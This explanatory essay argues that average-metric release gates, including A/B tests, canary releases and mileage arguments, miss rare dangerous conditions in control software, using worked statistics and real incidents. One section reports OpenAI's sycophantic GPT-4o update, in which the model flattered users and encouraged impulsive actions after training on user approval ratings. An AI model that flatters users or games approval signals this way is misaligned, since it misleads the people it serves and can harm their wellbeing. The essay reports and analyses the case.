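# Why A/B tests and average metrics miss rare unsafe conditions in control software

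## Controllers, release gates and two meanings of safe

A controller is software that reads sensors, or the state of a larger system, and repeatedly decides what a machine or system does next. Teams change their controllers often. Before a new version goes into wide use, they usually compare it with the old one on an average, such as collisions per million kilometres or failed requests per day, and release it if the average is no worse. This comparison is good at catching faults that appear in ordinary use, but poor at catching faults that appear only in circumstances so rare that the test hardly included them. A new version can therefore have a better average than the old one and still be dangerous in those circumstances.

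The speed controller of a delivery vehicle uses camera or radar data, road speed and wheel slip to adjust acceleration and braking many times a second. An aircraft collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft by their transponder signals, estimates how close they will come, and issues an instruction to climb or descend when the predicted gap is too small. In a data centre, a scheduler monitors the load on thousands of machines and assigns the next job to one of them. A bad scheduling decision does not injure anyone directly, but sending too much work to the few machines still running after a power fault can bring down a service that a hospital relies on.

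In all of these systems, each decision changes the situation the next one has to handle. For example, a vehicle that brakes slightly late reaches the next bend going slightly faster. A small code change can therefore barely affect behaviour on a dry road but greatly change it where the tyres have little grip.

### From a changed version to full service

The baseline is the version now in service, and the variant is the changed version a team proposes as its replacement. The team usually tests the variant offline first, feeding it recorded sensor data and examining its decisions. The recording cannot react to those decisions, so if the variant brakes earlier than the recorded vehicle did, the cars behind still move as they did in the recording. The team therefore moves on to simulation, where a model of the road and its traffic responds to the controller's actions.

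A United Nations working party is developing a common sequence of this kind for automated driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes its parts: virtual tests, proving-ground tests, public-road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in service. The tests use scenarios from the system's operational design domain, the range of conditions its maker designed it for.

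A release gate is the rule by which a team accepts or rejects a variant before wider deployment. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one at Waymo, the robotaxi company. Waymo assembles concrete scenarios for a given operational design domain, runs the candidate software through each in simulation, and scores every run for collisions and serious injury. It then aggregates the scores to see whether the candidate meets the acceptance criteria. To check the simulator, Waymo also compares simulated results with test-track results for the same software.

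Other gates use live traffic. In an A/B test, the team randomly assigns units (users, vehicles or single trips) to the baseline or the variant and compares their outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a difference too large to be chance suggests that the software caused it. A team with many metrics can name one as decisive. *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (Auer, Ros and colleagues, 2021), a review of 128 papers, calls this the "overall evaluation criteria". Most of the published work concerns websites and similar software, but carmakers have begun to run A/B tests too. *An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software* (Liu, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) describes A/B testing of an energy-management function in 50 company cars.

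In a canary release, the team gives the variant to a small part of the fleet or traffic and widens that part only if no harm shows. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines the practice as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, together with its evaluation. A canary release is meant to give early warning that something has broken, while an A/B test is used to find out whether the variant is better. In practice, teams tend to look at a few aggregate metrics at the end of both, each a single number that summarises many runs.

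If the variant passes, the whole fleet gets it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring after release that checks whether the vehicles meet the metrics used for approval. If a release was approved based on averages, this kind of monitoring checks the same averages.

### Average safety

An operating condition is a set of circumstances that affects how the controller behaves, such as rain, darkness, a heavy load, a failed sensor, or several of these at once. Some conditions are much more common than others. Reliability engineers record these differences in an operational profile, which *Software Reliability Theory* defines as the set of operations that the software can execute, along with the probability of each. For a controller, listing conditions is more useful than listing operations, because the profile then gives the share of use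 in each condition.

An edge case is a rare or extreme condition, whether or not the controller fails in it. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, dislikes companies using the term to dismiss embarrassing incidents. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that a rare event with severe consequences still needs handling, and he prefers to define edge cases by what the training data lack. For example, a system trained on dry and wet roads may have no basis for responding to a flooded one.

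Average safety is the rate of harm over all use, with each condition weighted by its share:

R = Σ p(c) × f(c)

The sum runs over all operating conditions c, where p(c) is the share of use in condition c and f(c) is the failure rate in that condition. The shares add up to 1. A lower R means a safer controller in this sense. The formula gives every failure equal weight. Op den Camp and de Gelder use a fuller version that also multiplies each term by the consequence of a crash, such as the severity of injury, and sums over all scenarios in the operational design domain.

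Developers and regulators often set requirements on a quantity close to R. A common requirement for automated driving is a "positive risk balance", which means that the system must reduce risk on average compared with human drivers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies this test separately at several levels of injury, multiplies the system's rate by a factor before the comparison, and leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The test therefore separates harm by severity but not by the condition in which it occurs. A related principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one before it. A release gate that checks only whether the variant's average is no worse than the baseline's applies the same idea to a software update.

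Average safety is arguably what matters, because if the shares and rates are right, R multiplied by the number of trips gives the expected number of failures, and an operator who lowers R can expect fewer of them. But R weights each condition's failure rate by its share of trips, so a condition that comes up on one trip in ten thousand adds only a ten-thousandth of its failure rate to R, however high that rate is. These shares also change when the same vehicles move to a wetter city or winter arrives, which changes R even if the software stays the same.

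### Situational safety

Situational safety will mean, from here on, a rate of harm below a stated limit in every condition in which the controller may operate:

f(c) < L for every permitted condition c

This is a working definition that does not come from any standard. It does not use the shares, so a condition cannot pass merely because it is rare. L can vary between conditions. An operator might accept a higher rate in a blizzard than on a dry afternoon, provided someone has stated the figure and can defend it.

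The word "permitted" means the team can either improve the controller in a bad condition or keep it out of that condition. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses the example of a system for traffic jams that must stay off, or ask the driver to take over, under certain conditions. If the driver does not respond in time, the system brings the car to a controlled stop in its lane. Such a ban works only when the system recognises the condition.

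Aviation has the clearest precedent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, found that its advisory groups were treating critical systems inconsistently and asked for a common approach. In the notice that assigned the task, FAA (2006) distinguished average risk from "specific risk", the risk to an airplane under certain conditions, such as flying with a hidden fault. The working group's 2010 final report defined specific risk as "the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition". The group found it harder to agree on what to do about it and recorded seven dissenting opinions on hidden faults. The rule that eventually followed, FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from a combination of two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight.

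The guidance that accompanies the rule uses both kinds of safety. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is likely to occur over the life of all airplanes of a type, divided by their total hours, which is another form of R. But if a failure arises only in certain phases of flight, the analyst should check that the risk meets the criteria in those phases rather than average it over a flight of mean duration. For a condition that the airplane is designed to meet, such as flight in cloud or landing in very low visibility, FAA advises that the analyst should usually assume a probability of 1. When p(c) is set to 1, f(c) itself must meet the criteria, however rare the condition is, which is very nearly the definition of situational safety. An appendix lists exceptions for which a manufacturer may use a smaller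 probability.

Road rules have gone less far. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025), the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 ties its acceptance criteria to the system's operational design domain, while the United Nations' Regulation 157 does not. Even the European wording does not rule out averaging across all conditions in the domain, including wet nights and dry afternoons.

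### How the two relate, and what situational safety is not

Neither kind of safety guarantees the other. Suppose a data centre's operator requires at most 20 failures per million hours on average and fewer than 100 per million in any single condition. Power is partially lost in one hour out of a thousand. Scheduler A fails once per million ordinary hours, but once per hundred hours of partial power loss. It averages about 11 failures per million hours, which meets the first requirement. During a power loss, its rate is 10,000 per million, a hundred times the limit for a single condition.

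Scheduler B fails 90 times per million hours in every condition, so it stays under the limit of 100 everywhere but misses the average requirement by a wide margin. This can happen only because the operator set a stricter limit for the average than for each condition. A weighted average never exceeds the largest value in it, so a scheduler that stays below 100 in every condition also averages below 100. If the operator had set the same limit for both, situational safety would therefore have guaranteed average safety. The reverse would still not hold, because scheduler A would meet the limit on average but exceed it in some conditions.

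Worst-case safety is a stricter demand: no run in any permitted condition may end in harm, however unlikely that run is. FAA applies reasoning of this type to single faults. The designer must assume that any one component fails during a flight, regardless of the probability, and must show that the result is not catastrophic. Situational safety, by contrast, tolerates failures at a low enough rate. (Tail measures such as conditional value at risk, the average of the worst stated fraction of outcomes, lie between the average and the worst case.)

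Situational safety comes closer to the worst case as the team divides the conditions more finely. If "night driving" is one condition, failures on flooded roads barely affect an average over mostly dry nights. If the team keeps dividing until each condition describes one possible trip in full detail, that trip either fails or does not, so any limit below 1 on the probability of failure prohibits failure. The useful division lies between these extremes, at the points where the controller starts to behave differently. Those points are hard to find, and a team can seldom be sure it has found them all.

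Whether a change treats groups of users fairly is a separate question from whether its risk is acceptable. Experimentation tools commonly break results down by age, gender or country, and Auer and colleagues note that some alert the team when a change affects one group adversely. But drivers of every age might run the same intolerable risk on a flooded road, and the risk might differ between two countries while staying well below the limit in both. The same tools can easily be used to check safety if the team breaks results down by operating condition and the test contains enough runs in each one.

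### The running example

Suppose a delivery company uses the same speed controller in all its vans. The company has written a variant that estimates tyre grip in a new way. The new estimate is better than the old one on almost every surface, but it is badly wrong when there is standing water on the road at night and the cameras pick up reflections instead of the road surface. Standing water at night is condition X, and the company allows its vans to drive in it. A failure is a trip with a collision that a suitable speed would have prevented. The figures are fictitious.

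| | Ordinary trips | Condition X |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all trips | 9,999 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Baseline failures | 20 per million trips | 1 in 1,000 trips |
| Variant failures | 10 per million trips | 1 in 20 trips |

The release gate is an A/B test. The company randomly assigns trips to the two versions until each has driven 10,000, and it accepts the variant if its overall failure rate is no higher than the baseline's. Nobody at the company knows the figures in the table. When they decide, the engineers have only one failure rate for each version.

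## How a comparison of averages accepts an unsafe variant

The delivery company's engineers cannot get from one failure rate for each version to a judgement about standing water at night. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The gate accepts the variant if its estimated mean failure rate is no higher than the baseline's.
2. That mean weights each operating condition by its share of the test.
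3. A rare condition has a very small share of the test, or none.
4. Nobody can infer how the variant behaves in the rare condition from how it behaves elsewhere.

It follows that the company learns almost nothing about the rare condition when the variant passes.

The word "almost" can be made exact. Write q(X) for the share of test trips in condition X, and f(X) and f(o) for a version's failure rates in X and on ordinary trips. Chance aside, the variant passes as long as

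f_variant(X) ≤ f_baseline(X) + [(1 − q(X)) / q(X)] × [f_baseline(o) − f_variant(o)]

In the running example, X makes up 1 trip in 10,000, and on ordinary trips the variant has 10 fewer failures per million than the baseline. The right-hand side is then about 0.10. So even if the company measured both averages perfectly, it would accept a variant that failed on one X trip in ten, about a hundred times the baseline's rate. The more the variant improves on ordinary trips, the more failures in X the comparison allows. If the test contains no X trips, q(X) is zero and the comparison sets no limit on failures in X.

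The gate also measures only the difference between versions, so any harm they share cancels out. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, constructs two cases that match on every measure of change. In one, ten test items have an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after the change. If the company's old controller had also failed on one X trip in 20, the test would have shown no difference in X, however long it ran.

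A rare condition such as X makes up a small share of any A/B test that samples trips as they occur. In simulation, a team can include as many X trips as it likes, but only if it already suspects that X matters.

### Do small changes have small effects?

An engineer could reasonably dispute the last premise, because a variant is seldom a new system. The company has changed only one estimator in the controller, and the old version has driven through standing water for years. In most of engineering, a small change has a small effect. For example, a slightly thicker beam bends slightly less. So if the variant behaves like the baseline on thousands of ordinary trips, it should also behave much like the baseline in X.

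Regulators accept arguments of this type. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give two examples. In the United States, a medical device maker can win simplified approval by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law applies a rule much like GAMAB to changes in a system.

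The same paper works out how much confidence the argument needs. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails on a random demand with probability p, and believes with confidence c that the new one is no worse. If the belief is right, the new system's failure probability is at most p. If it is wrong, that probability could be anything up to 1. The expected failure probability can therefore be as high as

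c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p) × c

In X, the baseline fails once in 1,000 trips. Even if an engineer is 99% sure that the variant is no worse there, its expected failure rate could be as high as about 11 in 1,000, eleven times the baseline's. Nearly all of that comes from the remaining 1% of doubt, because the bound assumes that a worse variant fails on every trip. This is deliberately pessimistic, since few faulty controllers fail every time, but it shows that "we only changed one thing" is not a sufficient argument unless it makes the engineer nearly certain. A failure probability on a random demand is also an average over use, so a new system can be no worse by that measure and still be much worse in X.

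We often can't be that certain about control software, because it contains thresholds. Suppose the van's controller switches to a slower wet-road mode when its grip estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls below 0.40. The variant's estimate is 0.02 higher than the old one. The van still uses normal mode on dry asphalt, at 0.80, and wet-road mode on ice, at 0.10. But a road that used to score 0.39 now scores 0.41, and the van takes it at full speed. Few trips fall in the narrow band between the old and new boundaries, so the objection is right that the overall failure rate hardly changes, but the effect on those few trips is large.

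A fault can likewise appear only after a mode switch. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a fault in firmware sent that October to cars in the early-access group for its Full Self-Driving software. The update interrupted communication between two chips when a car woke from Sentry Mode or Summon Standby Mode, in which one of the chips sleeps to save power. The neural networks on that chip then ran unevenly and registered negative speeds for other vehicles, which could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla received 39 customer reports that might be related, knew of no crashes, and began sending a correction within two days.

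The filing does not describe Tesla's tests before the release, so it is evidence of how a fault can hide, but not of how a release check failed. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it was "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions with internal QA", according to the Australian car site Carsales. Waking from standby is fairly ordinary for a parked car, which probably explains why the reports came so quickly. A fault triggered only by standing water at night would take longer to show up.

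A fault in a branch, a part of a program that runs only when some condition holds, is the extreme case. It has no effect on any metric until that condition arises.

Engineers can sometimes reason from one condition to another. If they could prove that the variant's chosen speed never differs from the baseline's by more than 1 km/h, whatever the sensors report, they would have good grounds for trusting the variant in X. But that proof would come from analysing the code, and the A/B test would add little to it.

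### Dilution, absence and missing measures

A gate that compares averages can accept an unsafe variant in three ways, and fixing one often does not fix the others.

Dilution occurs when harm happens during the test and the metric records it, but improvements elsewhere outweigh it. The problem is familiar in ordinary A/B testing. *Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) gives the example of a new interface feature that makes experienced users more productive but drives newcomers away, and still has a positive average effect.

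Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much dilution occurs when software users move to a newer language model. They asked each of three successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times per question. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. The average score rose in six of the nine comparisons (three upgrade paths on three benchmarks), and in each of those six, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times as a check, they found no spurious changes.

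A gate based only on the average would have passed all six. However, these results come from exam questions rather than operating conditions, and a wrong answer doesn't injure anyone. Xu and Wu also chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to change, so the shares would probably be smaller on easier ones. As a case from practice, they cite OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said in July 2026 that the team had concentrated on average and median usage before launching GPT-5.6 Sol and had missed cases in the long tail where usage was substantially higher.

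An unsafe variant can pass a test because the dangerous condition is absent from it. This happened before Google Cloud's outage of June 2025. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control, a system that checks requests against quotas and other policies, and released the code region by region, much as in a canary release. According to Google's incident report, which the developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the faulty code "was never exercised during this rollout" because it ran only after a certain kind of policy change.

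That change came two weeks later. According to Google's account, which the software firm Ventrata reposted, someone entered a policy with unintended blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code tried to read the missing values, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* mentions tens of thousands of outage reports, for Google Cloud and for services such as Spotify and Discord. A slower rollout would have helped only if such a policy had arrived during it. Google believed it would have caught the fault in staging if it had used a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code separately from its release.

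When a measure is missing, the harm occurs during the test, but no metric records it. If the delivery vans logged only collisions that set off an airbag, slower collisions would not appear in the results, whether the road was wet or dry. Sometimes the two versions then look equal, and sometimes the defective one looks better because leaving out a safety function saves time or money.

*When Is RTL Better?* (2026) found both effects in digital circuit design. It paired 12 sound designs with versions containing a deliberate defect. An evaluation that checked the relevant requirement ranked the sound design higher every time. One incomplete evaluation, whose rankings followed the number of logic cells, ranked the defective version higher in six pairs. In two of the defective designs, losing required behaviour produced a large apparent saving. The other incomplete evaluations rated every pair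 as a tie. Twelve pairs are too few to estimate the rate of wrong rankings precisely; the 95% interval for six out of 12 is about 25% to 75%.

If averaging diluted the harm, the team can find it by breaking down the existing results by condition. If the condition never occurred during the test, reanalysis won't help because there is no data on it. If the test didn't record a measure that would show the harm, adding more trips won't supply one.

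Dilution is different from Simpson's paradox, although people sometimes use that name for all of these cases. In Simpson's paradox, a version is worse in every condition but looks better overall because it met the easy conditions more often. Suppose a baseline has 20 failures per million trips by day and 60 by night, and a variant has 25 and 70. If the baseline drives half its trips at night and the variant only a tenth, their averages are 40 and 29.5, so the worse version looks better. Random assignment largely prevents this by giving both versions the same mix of trips, but a canary release on hand-picked vans might not. In dilution, both versions can meet exactly the same mix, and the average correctly shows that the variant fails less often overall.

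### What the delivery company's test can detect

The true averages in the running example follow from the failure rates and shares:

Baseline: 0.9999 × 20 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 20.1 failures per million trips

Variant: 0.9999 × 10 + 0.0001 × 50,000 = 15.0 failures per million trips

The variant is about a quarter better on average and 50 times worse in X.

There is a 37% chance (0.9999 to the power of 10,000) that none of the variant's 10,000 test trips falls in X, and about a 5% chance that the test records at least one variant failure in X. Both figures assume that every trip has the same independent chance of meeting X. But standing water occurs on a few wet nights, so a test in a dry fortnight might contain none of it.

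Failures are so rare that in about 70% of such tests neither version would fail even once. The gate counts this tie as a pass. Overall, the company would accept the variant about 88% of the time.

A much longer test makes a wrong decision more likely if the company still looks only at the average. With ten million trips per version, the engineers could expect about 50 failures in X from the variant and one from the baseline. Across all conditions, the expected totals would be 150 for the variant and 201 for the baseline, so the variant would pass more than 99 times in 100. The long test would provide enough data to reveal the problem in X, which the short test usually would not, but the company would miss it by looking only at the average.

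At a million trips a day, the variant would fail about 15 times a day and the baseline about 20, so the variant is the better choice if only the total matters. But about 5 of those 15 failures would occur in X, where the baseline fails about once every ten days. The company could avoid most of those 5 by using the new estimator on ordinary roads and the old one in X, which would bring the average down to 10.1 failures per million trips. To do this, it would need to know that X was a problem, which it cannot learn from a single average. It would also need a way to recognise X, perhaps from weather data, since the cameras misread the road there.

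The variant's advantage also depends on the weather staying the same:

| Share of trips in X | Baseline failures per million | Variant failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20.1 | 15.0 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 21.0 | 60.0 |

Just above 2 trips in 10,000, the variant becomes worse on average too. One wet winter could be enough.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

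OpenAI has published a detailed account of a measure missing from its review of a chat model release. The case is useful here because most of the company's several layers of review gave favourable results, although it doesn't involve a controller and the harm was not confined to a rare condition.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

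The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's offline evaluations scored candidate models on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to each model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested frontier models for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and put them through red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Once a model looked like an improvement, OpenAI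 ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing aggregate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process, which included no evaluation for sycophancy.

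OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because a few testers had misgivings. It launched the model, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Part of the problem was that thumbs ratings were both a training reward and a metric in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to score well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of the model changes over time.

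The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

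Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside OpenAI, explains the episode much as the company does in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). He writes that OpenAI had no measurement for what was wrong, and that engineers tend to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He also asks whether the new model might have been a far better assistant in most conversations and unfit only for personal reflection and debate. If so, dilution also played a part. OpenAI's account gives no A/B results by type of conversation, so outsiders cannot tell.

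OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It said it would block a release based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow its published principles of behaviour. Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and OpenAI would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. The sycophancy evaluations add the measure that was missing in April. OpenAI still depends on testers and early users to notice faults that nobody has yet thought to measure, and on managers being willing to delay a launch when they do.

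## How much testing a rare failure requires

Even if a team measures the right thing and its test occasionally includes the dangerous condition, the team still needs enough runs to see a failure. How many it needs depends mainly on how rare the failure is. The failures that matter most in control software usually require far more runs than any test the team has planned.

### What follows from a test without failures

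The delivery company's variant would have about an 86% chance of completing its 10,000 test trips without a failure. After a failure-free test, the engineers would want to know how high the true failure rate could still be.

If a version fails with probability p on each trip, and the trips are independent, the probability of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only one time in 20:

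(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n trips without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

"Confidence" here means that if the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the test would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time. It does not mean a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a probability also depends on which failure rates seemed plausible before the test.

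After 10,000 clean trips, the bound is 300 failures per million, 15 times the baseline's ordinary rate of 20. The company would need 150,000 clean trips to lower the bound to 20 per million. The variant's true average is 15 per million, so it should pass, but it would complete 150,000 trips without a failure only about one time in ten. If it failed once, the company would need about 237,000 trips to support the same claim.

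A stricter level of confidence requires more testing. At 99%, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) applies this to systems that act only on demand, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. To claim fewer than one failure per 1,000 demands, the assessor needs about 4,600 demands without a failure. To claim fewer than one per 10,000, the assessor needs about 46,000.

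Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. But their test cases did not follow the mix of demands that the reactor would produce in operation, so the formula did not strictly apply. According to Littlewood, experts weighed this test together with the other evidence and agreed on a claim of one failure per 1,000 demands, not the one per 10,000 originally required. (A review of the rest of the plant's safety case showed that this was enough.)

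In the running example, the variant fails in condition X, standing water at night, on five of every million trips. The company would need about 599,000 ordinary trips for a 95% chance of seeing this failure at least once. On average, those trips would include three failures in X and six elsewhere. An engineer might well notice the water by reading all nine collision reports, but not from the total alone.

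If the company already suspected X and could deliberately send vans out in it, 59 trips would give the same 95% chance. Showing that the variant is as safe as the baseline in X would take about 3,000 trips in X without a failure, because the baseline fails there only once in 1,000 trips. In ordinary use, it would take about 30 million trips to encounter X that often.

### Failure rates of one in a billion

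Some systems have much stricter requirements than a delivery van. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for flight control. Such a system runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. If a team runs several copies at once and stops at the first failure, the expected length of the test is 10¹⁰ hours divided by the number of copies:

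| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these durations are too short for a sound conclusion. Stopping a test at the first failure carries a high chance of rejecting a good system or accepting a bad one, and waiting for more failures takes longer. Butler and Finelli add that teams can seldom afford more than ten copies of such systems.

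A team might hope to get by with little testing of the latest version of a program by using its whole debugging history. Reliability-growth models are designed for this. The team tests the program until it fails, removes the bug and tests again. The model fits a trend to the falling failure rate and extrapolates it to the latest version.

Butler and Finelli used published data on six programs to estimate how long testing would take to make software reliable enough for flight control. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight controller that processes ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued perfectly, the team would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last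 bug that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even for a slow system with one input a minute, tested at 1,000 times normal speed, the wait would be 19 to 66 years.

Each correction makes the next bug harder to find. Littlewood shows this in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. He also cites IBM data in which about a third of software faults would each appear only once in about 5,000 years of use.

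For safety, Littlewood is more concerned that the last correction may have introduced a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault could be. A trend in earlier versions cannot rule this out. He therefore recommends treating a corrected program as new and counting only its operation since the correction.

Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the system follow the majority. If each version failed once per million executions, independently of the others, a system that ran once a second would fail with a probability of only about 10⁻⁸ per hour. But in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions, which Butler and Finelli discuss, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood explains that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written by teams that never speak to each other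 tend to fail on the same ones.

### The mileage argument for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies similar arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

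A real fleet will probably have some fatal crashes, so the developer will have to estimate their rate. To get within 20% of the true rate, again with 95% confidence, it would need to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human injury rate.

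Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that driverless cars are safe, in terms of deaths and injuries, before the public uses them, and that developers need other methods as well. The blog Driverless Future calls this framing mistaken, arguing that rates of minor, injury and fatal crashes tend to rise and fall together. A developer could therefore learn a lot from the more frequent kinds, and 5.4 million miles without an injury crash would already be informative. The blog adds that motorway miles are easier than city miles, that developers can correct a fault in every car at once or ground the whole fleet, and that delaying a safe car also leads to deaths.

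The point about minor crashes is reasonable for faults that cause crashes of every severity, such as a general tendency to brake late. The blog Driverless Future concedes that the relationship between crash types will be different for self-driving cars than for human drivers, but doubts that a car could be good at avoiding minor crashes and bad at avoiding fatal ones. A controller like the delivery company's variant could be both, with fewer bumps on ordinary roads and more high-speed collisions on flooded ones.

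Grounding a fleet limits the harm after someone has noticed a fault, but it provides no evidence before release. Correcting the software also raises Littlewood's question of whether the miles driven before the change still count. The blog is right that total mileage hides differences between roads, but a developer who wants separate results for each type of road needs more miles. The consequences of delay affect how much uncertainty society should accept, but they don't change the uncertainty itself.

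The arithmetic still holds despite the objection, which mostly supports the need for other evidence that Kalra and Paddock had already called for. Their fleet size of 100 cars is outdated, however. At the same speed and hours, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks. But a fleet of that size is probably already carrying the public, and its software may change in that time. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the safety of machine-learning components, still calls it impractical to demonstrate the rate of rare catastrophic events by mileage alone.

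### Comparing two versions

In an A/B test, chance affects two failure rates instead of one, so the team needs more data. If two versions fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of trips each of them needs is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 means that two equally safe versions will appear to differ in only 5% of tests. The 0.84 means that the test has 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. When failures are rare, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, and the formula simplifies to

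n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the company wants to know whether a new version has doubled the failure rate from 20 to 40 per million. It needs 7.85 × 0.00006 / 0.00002², or about 1.2 million trips with each version. By then it could expect about 24 failures from one version and 47 from the other. Smaller changes take much more data:

| Change to detect, in failures per million | Trips needed with each version |
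|---|---|
| From 20 to 40 | 1.2 million |
| From 20 to 30 | 3.9 million |
| From 20 to 22 | 82 million |

The company's actual test has 10,000 trips per version. Over that many trips, the old version would be expected to fail 0.2 times, and a version with twice the failure rate 0.4 times. The test would almost certainly show no significant difference, even if the new version were twice as dangerous.

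Detecting the true difference between the baseline (20.1 failures per million trips) and the variant (15.0) would take about 10.6 million trips per version, and the result would favour the variant. If the engineers compared only trips in X, they would need roughly 160 of those per version, or 1.6 million trips overall, though the formula is only approximate when it predicts so few failures. The more dangerous difference is therefore easier to detect than the overall improvement, but only if the engineers separate the X trips from the rest.

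### Early looks and small releases

The sample-size formula assumes that the team analyses the data once, at a time fixed in advance. But engineers often have a dashboard that updates every day. If they stop as soon as it shows a significant difference, they are more likely to mistake random variation for a real difference. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, two identical versions will appear to differ at some point in about 14% of tests. With 20 checks, this rises to about 25%.

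It often makes sense to stop a test early at signs of harm, but not at signs of success. Stopping for a false alarm loses the team some time, whereas stopping at the first favourable result may lead it to release a worse controller.

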